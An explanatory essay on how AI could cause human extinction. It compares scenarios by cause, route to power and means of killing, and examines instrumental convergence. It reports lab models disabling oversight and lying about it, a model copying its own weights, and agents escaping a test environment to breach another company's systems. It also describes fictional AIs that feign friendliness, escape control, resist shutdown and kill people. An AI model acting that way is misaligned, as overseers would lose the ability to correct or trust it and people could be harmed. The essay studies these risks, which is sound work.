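# AI extinction scenarios with and without cyberattacks or bioweapons

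## What must an account of AI-caused extinction explain?

An AI extinction scenario is an account of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause the death of every living human. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the possibility of machines escaping human control before today's AI systems existed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts, that some experts find human extinction plausible. Others reject the idea, either because they expect AI systems never to acquire the necessary capabilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

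The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two leading AI companies. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. On 8 September he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". International Business Times Australia reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* that his thread had tens of millions of views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, known as alignment science, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He added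 that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

In the posts that news outlets quoted, neither Coxon nor Hubinger described how people would die. Coxon wrote of systems that could "hack anything", transform any field overnight and acquire power and resources. Hubinger, according to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, said he feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI.

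Coxon and Hubinger gave a reason to expect an AI that nobody could stop, but they did not take up how it would kill people. *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an Axios explainer, gives a reasonable answer, which is mainly weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure. Malicious people might use AI to create biological or chemical weapons, or a rogue AI might develop such weapons itself or cripple the infrastructure that humanity depends on. The explainer also mentions a ruinous centralisation of power and covers recursive self-improvement.

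### Extinction, existential catastrophe and disempowerment

The same explainer shows how loosely people use the word "doom". Researchers and executives often quote a "p(doom)", their personal probability that AI ends in disaster. Axios pointed out that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. It then listed several estimates together, including 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei's range is not directly comparable with Hubinger's figure of more than 10%. Hubinger was estimating the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years, while Amodei's range, as Axios gives it, is for an undated "catastrophic outcome", which could leave billions of people alive.

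Human extinction is the death of every living human. A war or epidemic that kills most people but leaves survivors is not extinction, and the survivors may rebuild. Existential catastrophe is a broader term that covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. One such loss is a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Another is permanent disempowerment, in which people stay alive, perhaps in comfort, but lose any real influence over their future for good.

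People inside AI companies conflate extinction with other catastrophes as readily as journalists do. In a post that appears in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that are hard for humans to check, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something "similarly bad". Scholars do this too. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reviewed writings from both sides of the debate. They found that an article by Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, apparently uses "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms, and that an influential article on existential risk by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith doesn't define the term.

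Their remedy is to use "existential risk" primarily for extinction, since most of the current discussion is about extinction, although philosophers such as Toby Ord also include permanent collapse and inescapable dystopia. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on how to respond when AI systems escape control, notes in a footnote that an irreversible loss of control will not always lead to extinction and may instead leave humanity indefinitely in a dystopia or completely marginalised. If "existential risk" is used in the narrow sense, readers can overlook that outcome or mistake an argument for it for an argument that everyone dies. Swoboda and colleagues describe Carlsmith's scenarios as running from disempowerment to extinction. The step from disempowerment to extinction needs its own explanation, because an AI that could kill everyone might not do so.

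### Cause, route to power and means of killing

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, the steps by which it happens, and what could stop it. A threat model for extinction has to include a cause, a route to power and a means of killing.

The cause is the reason the harm begins. In misuse, a person or group wants to do harm and AI helps them. In misalignment, an AI system pursues goals that differ from those its developers intended. Accidents involve neither kind of purpose and result from failures such as faulty code or bad advice in a high-stakes setting. Competition makes the other causes more likely, because companies or states that fear losing a race cut back on safeguards. Coxon made this complaint about Anthropic, writing that the company understands the stakes but believes it must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. Bengio and colleagues describe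 the same pressure as a temptation to cut safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop.

The route to power is how an AI system, or the people using it, could gain the ability to do harm on that scale without anyone stopping them. For an AI acting on its own, Bengio and colleagues list abilities such as long-term planning, deception, persuasion and making copies of itself. The system would also need opportunities to act, such as access to the internet or cloud computing, permission to run code or spend money, and perhaps a role in critical infrastructure such as an energy grid. It might not have to fight for control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes scenarios in which people passively cede control from those in which AI systems actively undermine it, and adds that people might also release a highly autonomous system on purpose.

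The means of killing is the physical process by which people die, such as disease or starvation. "Bioweapon" describes a means, while "conflicting goals" describes a cause. If a misaligned AI escaped control and released an engineered disease, one newspaper could accurately report a biological attack and another could accurately report an AI whose goals conflicted with human survival. The rogue AI in the Axios explainer comes close to this case. It evades oversight, copies itself, resists shutdown and develops biological or chemical weapons, though Axios adds that it might develop them "for nefarious actors", which would also involve misuse by people.

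| Account | Cause | Route to power | Means of killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious users, in Swoboda and colleagues | Misuse | AI gives people expertise that they lack; the AI itself needs no power | Weapons of mass destruction, biological and chemical ones above all |
| Rogue AI, in Axios | Misalignment, with some misuse | The AI evades oversight, copies itself and resists shutdown | Biological or chemical weapons, or an attack on infrastructure |
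| Conflicting goals, in Swoboda and colleagues | Misalignment | A superintelligent AI anticipates and counters every attempt to control it | Not stated |
| Passive loss of control, in Bengio and colleagues | Over-reliance on AI | People hand over decisions and other important functions | Not stated; people may survive |

Swoboda and colleagues find two main pathways in the literature on extinction. The first is accidents and misuse, which writers discuss largely in terms of weapons of mass destruction, so the cause is already tied to a means. This pathway doesn't require superintelligence, since an AI that is merely knowledgeable could help a malicious group. The second, which they call the more prominent concern, is an AI whose goals conflict with human interests. In their summary of the argument, people cannot specify exactly what they want, and an AI with almost any goal has reason to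 keep itself running and gather resources. Its abilities may grow very quickly, it resists correction, and humans eventually cannot regain control. The argument ends with that loss of control and does not explain how people would die. An engineered disease could be the means of extinction in either pathway, so asking whether a bioweapon or a misaligned AI is the greater danger compares a means with a cause.

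The distinction affects which safeguards help. A company that stops its model from helping malicious users reduces the risk of misuse but does little about a model that pursues harmful goals of its own. Better detection and treatment of disease would help against an epidemic, whoever started it, but not against an AI that killed by other means.

Standard classifications can hide the different roles a cyberattack can play in an extinction scenario. Bengio and colleagues place cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. This is a sensible arrangement for a reference work, but it can suggest that only malicious people would use such weapons. Yet in their chapter on loss of control, they note that an AI system might use offensive capabilities to hold off people trying to regain control, and they refer the reader back to the chapter on cyberattacks.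 Such an attack is part of how the AI gains power. In the Axios explainer, the attack disables infrastructure that people need, so it is closer to a means of killing.

Sceptics also dispute different parts of the account. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told the newspaper *El País* in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. If she is right, AI's indifference to human values is ruled out as a cause, but human misuse of AI is not. The experts who trust monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour dispute the route by which AI would gain power. Someone who doubts that any disease could reach everyone disputes one means of killing and may accept the rest of the account. But an account that doesn't specify the means also has a weakness, because nobody can check whether an unnamed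 process would reach everyone. Bengio and colleagues list a lack of detailed threat modelling among the key gaps in the evidence on loss of control.

### Superintelligence and misalignment

Hubinger's fear depends on both superintelligence and misalignment, and either could occur without the other. Superintelligence is still theoretical. The usual account of how it would arrive goes back to Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence might enter a cycle of ever faster improvement. Superintelligence may not have a clear threshold. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that an AI can become very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses enough human capabilities, even if it doesn't match people at everything. He added that the more capabilities it surpasses, the harder it becomes to tell how capable it is.

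Misalignment, by contrast, already occurs in small ways. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it arises. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A system may also learn the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. These failures don't require malice or consciousness. They also don't threaten lives, so an account of extinction needs a further argument for how misalignment could lead to a system that endangers everyone.

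### What existing systems can do

Neither Coxon nor Hubinger claims that an existing AI system could cause extinction. According to International Business Times Australia, Coxon told CNN that there is "no risk of extinction" at present because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart humanity. Coxon said the worst they can do is perhaps hack into something and damage infrastructure. Hubinger called the risk from present models low.

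Bengio and colleagues state that current systems lack the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control, though there are warning signs. In one laboratory study, models that researchers had told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. A model also copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to new servers. But models that behave this way typically fail in basic ways or get caught. An actual loss of control would require AI systems to combine many of these abilities over long periods and outside the laboratory.

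That finding covers only loss of control, and people could misuse AI without losing control of it. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 after they could not rule out that new models might help novices develop biological weapons. Helping a novice in this way would fall far short of causing extinction, but the finding does not address misuse. The finding also rests on evidence published before December 2025. The Singapore Consensus repeated it in August 2026 but cited the International AI Safety Report, so the repetition adds little independent support.

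In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped their testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 21 September, two weeks after Coxon's resignation, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) assessed the incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. Bengio co-chairs the Panel, a group of 40 experts appointed by the United Nations General Assembly. He said the incident had combined, in a real system outside the laboratory, three things that researchers had long feared together: an AI with the wrong goal, enough ability to act on it, and an environment that gave it the chance.

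The Panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals nobody gave them, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. The Panel defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Bengio and colleagues use a narrower definition, which applies only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Even under its broader definition, the Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

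## Which well-known scenarios name a weapon, and why do others leave it open?

Several of the most famous scenarios by researchers include a biological weapon, so the contrast between news reports that name weapons and researchers who name conflicting goals is weaker than it looks.

Six works contain fourteen different scenarios. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched how an AI might take over the world. He also popularised the paperclip example, in which an AI designed to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a short example in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told a longer story in Part II of *If Anyone Builds It,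 Everyone Dies* (2025).

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, has two endings, and everyone dies in one of them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) contains five short scenarios. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, also lists five in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* (September 2026), including the paperclip example.

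| Scenario | Cause | Means of killing | Does it name a weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips, Bostrom | An AI with a badly specified goal | The AI turns people into raw material | No |
| Takeover sketch, Bostrom | Misalignment | A deliberate strike, or destruction of the human habitat | Only as examples, for the strike |
| *AGI Ruin* | Misalignment | Microscopic machines kill everyone at once | Yes, nanotechnology |
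| *AI 2027*, the ending in which everyone dies | Misalignment, with a race between countries | Disease, then drones | Yes, biological |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Part II | Misalignment | Direct killing, or an overheated planet | Yes, biological, but the AI uses it to gain power |
| Unintended killing, Critch and Tsimerman | Economic competition | Mostly starvation | No |
| Killing by states, Critch and Tsimerman | Conflict between countries | War between automated armies | Yes, drones |
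| Killing by institutions, Critch and Tsimerman | Conflict between companies and governments | Disease | Yes, biological |
| Killing by individuals, Critch and Tsimerman | Misuse by small groups | An unspecified attack and the fighting that follows | No |
| Killing by AI, Critch and Tsimerman | Misalignment | War, then the AI uses the survivors as raw material | No |
| "We'll never know", Walsh in CNA | A superintelligent AI | Unknown | No |
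| Bioweapons, Walsh in CNA | A superintelligent AI | Disease | Yes, biological |
| Nuclear war, Walsh in CNA | AI interferes with nuclear command or supplies false intelligence | Mostly famine | Yes, nuclear |
| Other humans, Walsh in CNA | AI damages work, politics and relationships | Not stated | No |

Four of the fourteen scenarios name a biological weapon, and six name no weapon. None uses a cyberattack to kill people. Several include hacking, but as a way to gain power or distract an opponent. None closely resembles the attack on infrastructure that Axios describes.

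### How the endings work

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarises the four phases of his takeover sketch. First, researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself. The AI then takes over most of that work, and its abilities grow very quickly. Next, it makes a long-term plan in secret, pretends to be friendly and escapes human control if it needs to. Finally, it carries out the plan in the open.

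The book offers two versions of this final phase. In the first, the AI begins with a strike intended to kill everyone. Bostrom gives examples of weapons it might use, but adds that such an AI could probably devise more effective ones. In the second, the AI attacks nobody. It covers the Earth's surface, perhaps within days or weeks, with solar panels, nuclear reactors, supercomputers and rocket launchers, and people die because nowhere habitable is left.

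*AI 2027* names a weapon, but only at the end of a long story. A fictional American company finds signs that its best AI is working against it, but keeps using the AI because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The AI designs a successor that becomes a trusted adviser to the government. In 2029, a joint successor called Consensus-1 replaces the American and Chinese systems. It inherits the misaligned goals of both and runs a rapidly growing economy of robots. By mid-2030, people are in the way of its expansion. Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours, and drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

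*AI 2027* places humanity's last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, about two and a half years before anyone releases a disease. By 2030 governments obey the AI Consensus-1, which has armies of drones and controls most of the world's industry. The biological weapon is probably the easiest part of the story to replace, because even if a disease could not reach everyone, people would still need a way to regain control.

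In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI called Sable uses a biological weapon to gain power rather than to cause extinction. It has escaped from the company that built it but still needs people to keep the electricity on and the data centres running. It releases a disease that at first resembles a mild cold and later causes cancer. In the crisis that follows, people give Sable enormous computing power to search for treatments and use AI throughout the economy to replace lost workers. Humanity dies only after Sable has become superintelligent and can manage without people. Even then, the story leaves the means open. Sable may kill people directly, or its factories may produce so much heat that the planet becomes uninhabitable. Classifying the story as a bioweapon extinction scenario would therefore misdescribe how it ends.

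A page on the book's website, *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, calls the story an attempt to "give life to the arguments" in Part I. Yudkowsky uses his earlier example in *AGI Ruin* to make a stronger claim. He describes microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread around the world, enter people's bodies and kill everyone within the same second. He calls this a "lower-bound model", meaning that a sufficiently intelligent AI could do at least this much, and that whatever it actually did would be at least as deadly.

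### Sorting scenarios by intention

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, wrote their scenarios because people who hear warnings about extinction often ask "But how?" They classify the scenarios by who intends to kill, so each category can include different weapons.

The first question in Critch and Tsimerman's decision tree is whether anyone intended to kill. If nobody did, the deaths are unintentional, as when an economy run by machines stops growing food for people. If somebody did, the intention may belong to a state, to an institution such as a company, to an individual or small group, or to an AI. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first one it fits, so a killing counts as the AI's only if no human intended it. An intention to kill some people is enough, even if the other deaths are collateral damage. Critch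 and Tsimerman borrow this rule from criminal law, where an intention to murder one person can carry over to everyone the act kills.

These categories cover every case, because either somebody intended to kill or nobody did, and only a few kinds of actor could have intended it. Nobody could be as confident that a list of weapons was complete, especially if it had to include weapons an AI might invent.

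In the scenario about states, robots make countries self-sufficient, which means countries trade less and have less to lose from war. Governments replace soldiers with drones and program them to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a line. One small violation triggers another until a world war kills almost everyone. In the scenario about institutions, robotics companies become strong enough to defend themselves. One of them attacks a foreign country without permission, its own government responds with force, and similar conflicts break out around the world. Another company then releases lethal diseases while holding a private vaccine as a bargaining chip, but the bargaining fails and most people die.

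Critch and Tsimerman give much less detail about individuals. In their scenario, small groups who want humanity dead rehearse an attack in realistic simulated worlds until they have worked out the problems, and then carry it out. Critch and Tsimerman do not specify what the attack consists of.

The remaining scenario starts with an AI that produces content for social media. Imitating people has given it something like a human desire to survive, and it bribes and frightens an employee of another company into handing over a copy of a more general AI. The two systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. People who accept their rule fight those who reject it, and a large part of humanity dies. The survivors live pleasantly until the AIs have built an economy that does not need people. The AIs then use living things, including people, as fuel and building material.

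Of the AI scenarios, only this one clearly ends in human extinction. Critch and Tsimerman define "omnicide" as the killing of all *or almost all* humans. The war between states and the released diseases in their scenarios both leave survivors, so naming a weapon isn't enough to explain how the last people die.

### Reasons to leave the means open

The usual defence of leaving the weapon open is an analogy with chess. Stockfish, the leading chess program, beats the best human players, so anyone can predict that it will win its next game against a person, but predicting its moves would require playing as well as it does. *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's introduction to its views, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks his audience to think of the world as a larger chessboard. If machines one day use more information and look further ahead than people, he expects people to lose at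 some point.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument by distinguishing "easy calls" from "hard calls", according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). They consider it an easy call that humanity would lose to a superintelligent AI, but a hard call which strategy the AI would choose or what technologies it would invent.

The chess analogy shows that people can sometimes predict a result without predicting how it will happen. But people know from Stockfish's many past games that it wins, and nobody has watched a superintelligent AI compete with humanity. Chess players also start with equal pieces, while an AI would start in a world where people run the power stations and command the armies. Even a very strong chess player can lose after giving up a queen at the start. MIRI argues, however, that the stronger side has a greater advantage in the real world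 than in chess because it has many more options, so people could anticipate a hundred kinds of attack and still miss most of the possibilities.

The analogy also has a limit that matters more for extinction, which is that a chess game usually ends in checkmate with many pieces still on the board. Even if the comparison is sound, it supports predicting a loss of control, not extinction.

One practical reason to leave the means open is that readers who reject an example often reject the whole argument. Yudkowsky called his microscopic machines "diamondoid bacteria", after a family of strong, diamond-like materials, and a prominent critic of the AI safety movement cited the phrase as a reason to dismiss the risk from AI as "patently ridiculous". In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a computational physicist later found no scientific work that used the phrase and concluded that Yudkowsky had apparently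 invented it. The physicist did find a real research programme that had hoped to build factories from such materials, but its one experimental team gave up on diamond after ten months, with little more than a few poor images of the surface. The physicist guessed that the technology was at least 60 years away at the present rate of research, if it was possible at all.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised a similar objection to *AI 2027*. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argued that "bio doom" is far from certain even in the world the scenario describes. *AI 2027* assumes that AI will soon produce technologies far beyond today's, and Buterin asked what would happen if the defenders had them too. He wanted individuals to have their own AI that was loyal to them. The replies, in a discussion titled *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, showed that the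 two sides really disagreed about misalignment. Kokotajlo answered that nobody in the ending with bio doom learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. His co-author Eli Lifland thought it mattered more whether people in 2028 could tell if an AI was aligned.

Writers may also withhold details because a workable plan for killing everyone would help someone who wanted to do it. This is a good reason to leave out technical instructions, especially in scenarios where people misuse AI, since a superintelligent AI presumably wouldn't need the help. But when writers leave out details, outsiders can't easily tell whether they are withholding a dangerous answer or don't have one.

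### The arithmetic of steps and routes

A more general reason to be wary of detail is that every step a story requires can fail, so each added step lowers the chance that the whole story comes true. If a scenario needs five steps, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Yet the added detail may make the story more convincing, because readers find it easier to picture.

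A commenter on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* guessed that a million cooperating superintelligent AIs would have about a 50% chance of developing some extremely powerful form of self-copying nanotechnology, but only about a 5% chance of developing a version made of diamondoid. The commenter admitted to more or less inventing the figures, and the physicist disputed them. Still, they illustrate how someone can take the general threat seriously while thinking that the famous example is probably wrong.

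Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also make a scenario look less likely than it is. A critic can make almost anything look improbable by breaking an argument into many small steps and giving each a 50% chance. But if the first of the five steps has a 50% chance and each later one has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 33%.

A scenario that leaves the means open does not depend on any one method succeeding. MIRI argues that a superintelligent AI could prepare many methods of takeover at the same time and that only one would have to work. Suppose there are ten independent methods, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. Ruling out one method lowers that figure only to about 61%, so on these assumptions a critic who refutes one weapon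 at a time lowers the overall risk estimate slowly.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that the routes are independent, though. If the ten routes all succeed or all fail together, the chance that any succeeds is only 10%, the same as for a single route. They could plausibly fail together. For example, every route might require the AI to act unnoticed for a long time, in which case one reliable method of detecting and stopping it would block them all.

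The truth could also lie in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that human defences would stop all ten routes, and that otherwise each route has an independent 20% chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 45%.

| Assumption about ten routes at 10% each | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 65% |
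| Half the time a common defence stops them all | 45% |
| They all succeed or fail together | 10% |

A complete scenario combines steps that must all happen with one or more possible weapons, any of which would be enough. Before the choice of weapon matters, people have to build a sufficiently capable AI, it has to have harmful goals, and it has to get the opportunity to act on them. If each of these steps has a 50% chance given the ones before it, all three happen 12.5% of the time. If the AI then has a single weapon with a 10% chance of success, the overall chance of extinction is about 1%. With ten independent weapons, each with that same 10% chance, it is about 8%. Adding more weapons can never raise it above 12.5%. Leaving the means open makes an argument less dependent on any one weapon, but it cannot make up for weak evidence about the AI's goals or abilities.

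These numbers are made up to illustrate the reasoning, but they help show where people disagree. People who expect many independent routes to extinction won't think it matters that nobody can name the right one, while people who expect all the routes to share an obstacle will want to know how the AI gets past it.

### Can anyone test a threat without a mechanism?

Walsh lists the unnamed method first, under the heading "We'll never know", and finds the argument annoying. Believers say that only a superintelligence could predict what a superintelligence would do, so a sceptic has nothing to examine. Walsh compares asking a human for that prediction to asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war.

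The comparison partly supports both sides. Being unable to imagine nuclear war does not make a dog any safer from it. But the dog also cannot tell whether a danger it cannot imagine is real, and people who hear about an unnamed method of extinction are in much the same position.

Walsh arranges his five scenarios roughly from most vague to most precise, and he argues that this is also their order from least to most probable. As a general rule this would be wrong, because "an AI kills everyone with a virus" is one way "an AI kills everyone" could come true, so it can't be more probable. His order can still be reasonable if "we'll never know" covers only methods that nobody has thought of. It also reflects his view that superintelligence, which nuclear war and social breakdown don't require, may still be some distance away.

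His own list doesn't quite progress from vague to precise, either. In the scenario he considers most likely, AI causes mass unemployment, spreads misinformation, fractures politics and replaces human relationships, until society slowly loses the ability to support human life. He describes the cause in fair detail but does not say how the last people would die, so as an account of extinction it is no easier to test than the one he finds annoying.

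When a scenario names a weapon, readers can check it in ways they can't check a claim that an AI would think of something. Walsh argues that a new virus would have great difficulty killing everyone and that a nuclear war might kill about half of humanity, mainly through famine. He may be wrong about either, and the physical difficulty of reaching every human needs separate examination, but readers can check his claims against biology and the size of nuclear arsenals.

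His objection to the paperclip example concerns power instead. He argues that intelligence alone would not let an AI turn the planet into factories, because it would need planning permission and would face lawsuits and protesters. *AI 2027* answers this with a scenario in which Consensus-1 easily gets permission to build on land where people live, because trillions of dollars are at stake and the AI has already captured governments and the media. One can doubt that this would happen, but it is much easier to investigate than a general claim that a superintelligence would overcome political resistance.

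Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose to be concrete because they thought much of the project's value would disappear if they ended with an abstract claim that the AI would find a way to win. Researching the scenario and acting it out in tabletop exercises had forced them to think about details that usual discussions leave out. They say they are not particularly attached to the scenario, and they compare their task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

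MIRI tells people who find comfort in the lack of detail that not knowing the specifics does not make good and bad outcomes equally likely, just as a lottery ticket does not have a 50% chance of winning merely because it will either win or lose. This is correct, but it does not answer Walsh's objection. MIRI is arguing that most of the goals a superintelligent AI might have would be bad for people, while Walsh wants to know how an AI with such a goal would manage to kill everyone.

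A better reply is that people can test much of the argument without knowing the weapon. They can learn that Stockfish is stronger than any human by watching it play, even if they can't predict its moves. Researchers can likewise study whether AI systems hide their intentions, whether they resist correction and how they perform against human defenders in limited contests. The better the AI does in these contests, the more credible the threat. These tests provide evidence about the AI's goals and its route to power, but much less about whether it could reach every human, so that final step of the argument remains the hardest to test.

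When *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* appeared on the forum LessWrong, commenters used the analogy of a saboteur on a ship to debate how much a refuted example should change anyone's mind. One argued that if somebody warns that a lone saboteur will sink the ship, and always says he will do it by blowing up the boiler, then learning that he can't blow up the boiler is some evidence that the ship is safe. Another compared *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky's example is in the second of 43 points, to a 43-point warning about MacGyver, the television hero who improvises his way out of every trap. The comparison suggests that the danger lies in general resourcefulness rather than in any one trick.

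How much a flaw in the named weapon matters depends on why the scenario includes it. The story about Sable only illustrates an argument, so a flaw in its engineered disease does little damage to the argument. *AGI Ruin* uses its machines as a lower bound on what an AI could do, so they have to be possible. If they could never work, readers would need another reason to think that an AI could do at least that much. The physicist also pointed out that Yudkowsky had guessed in 1999 that nanotechnology of this kind would arrive by 2010. That failed prediction is a reason to give less weight to his judgement about what a superintelligence would find easy, and that judgement also supports other routes to extinction.

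An unnamed weapon is a gap in the evidence, not evidence of safety. That gap justifies concern and research into whether a common defence would work, but not great confidence in either direction. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene aggressively soon. An estimate that high requires near certainty that at least one route would work. The chess analogy can't justify that certainty because it assumes the AI has enough pieces to win.

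## Why would an AI with an unrelated goal endanger people?

In most scenarios where an AI kills everyone, its ultimate goal has nothing to do with killing. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He expected advanced AI systems of any design to protect themselves, resist changes to their goals and acquire resources, unless their designers took specific steps to prevent it.

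Bostrom (2012) developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* but avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out tax returns. They do it because trouble with the tax authorities would get in the way of many other things they want. Filing taxes is an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake.

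The argument has four premises:

1. Highly capable AI systems will pursue long-term goals.
2. Training may give them final goals that nobody intended.
3. Resources, continued operation and freedom from interference help with most final goals.
4. People use the same resources, and they can interfere with an AI or switch it off.

If all four are true, an AI could have a reason to harm people whatever its final goal happens to be.

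### Goals that nobody intended

MIRI calls an AI goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a particular result. The AI doesn't need desires or emotions to do this. The chess program Stockfish, for example, keeps playing to win and finds a new plan whenever its opponent blocks one. MIRI argues that solving difficult problems over long periods is essentially the same thing, because long projects run into surprises and require repeated course corrections. AI companies want systems that can do this, so they have a commercial reason to build goal-oriented AI.

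This is a good argument for expecting persistence, but a weaker one for expecting goals that extend far into the future. An AI could work persistently on software for a month and have no goals about what happens after it delivers the code. The danger comes from systems that pursue long-term results in the wider world.

Melanie Mitchell doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, which is an objection to the second premise. Bostrom answers this kind of objection with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. An AI could excel at all of these even if its only final goal were to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He argues that even if some moral truths would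 motivate anyone who fully understood them, an AI could be very good at planning without understanding them in that way.

The orthogonality thesis only concerns what is possible. Bostrom notes that it does not show how easy it would be to give an AI a particular goal, so the second premise also needs evidence about training. MIRI's main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it did not make people want as many as possible. It gave them simpler tastes, such as a liking for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to leave AI systems with similarly unreliable goals.

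The agent that ignored the moved coin went wrong in this way. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives similar examples, such as an agent that had learned to open chests with keys but began collecting keys instead when they were plentiful. Thorstad, a philosopher who criticizes the larger argument, doubts that we can learn much about advanced systems from such cases.

### What most goals have in common

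It may be impossible to guess the final goal of a future AI, but its instrumental goals could be easier to predict. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares these instrumental goals to stopping for fuel, which almost all drivers need to do wherever they are going.

An AI that wants to count sand can't do so after someone switches it off. If its developers give it a different goal, it will count less sand, so it has a reason to prevent the change. It could count faster with more computers and the energy to run them. The same reasoning applies to calculating the digits of pi or making paperclips. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of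 situations.

His version has exceptions that popular summaries often leave out. An agent might change its own goals to make a promise credible. It might not try to become more intelligent if it could rely on good advice. If it lacks the technology to gather resources easily, or if rivals have already taken them, gathering more may not be worth the effort.

Even an AI with a modest goal may keep using more resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the AI has nothing better to do and using the resources has no downside for it, it has no reason to stop. This example works only if even a tiny increase in the probability of success counts as promoting the goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental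 Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what promoting a goal means.

Philosophers also dispute whether agents have a reason to protect their goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that they don't, because an agent that has given up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing by its own standards. But an agent that still has the goal can foresee that giving it up will lead to less of what it now wants. If the agent cares about future results rather than its own consistency, that seems to be enough reason to protect the goal.

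### People as obstacles and as users of resources

In this argument, an AI has two motives for harming people, and Bostrom states both in a footnote. He writes that human beings might be threats and that they "certainly constitute physical resources".

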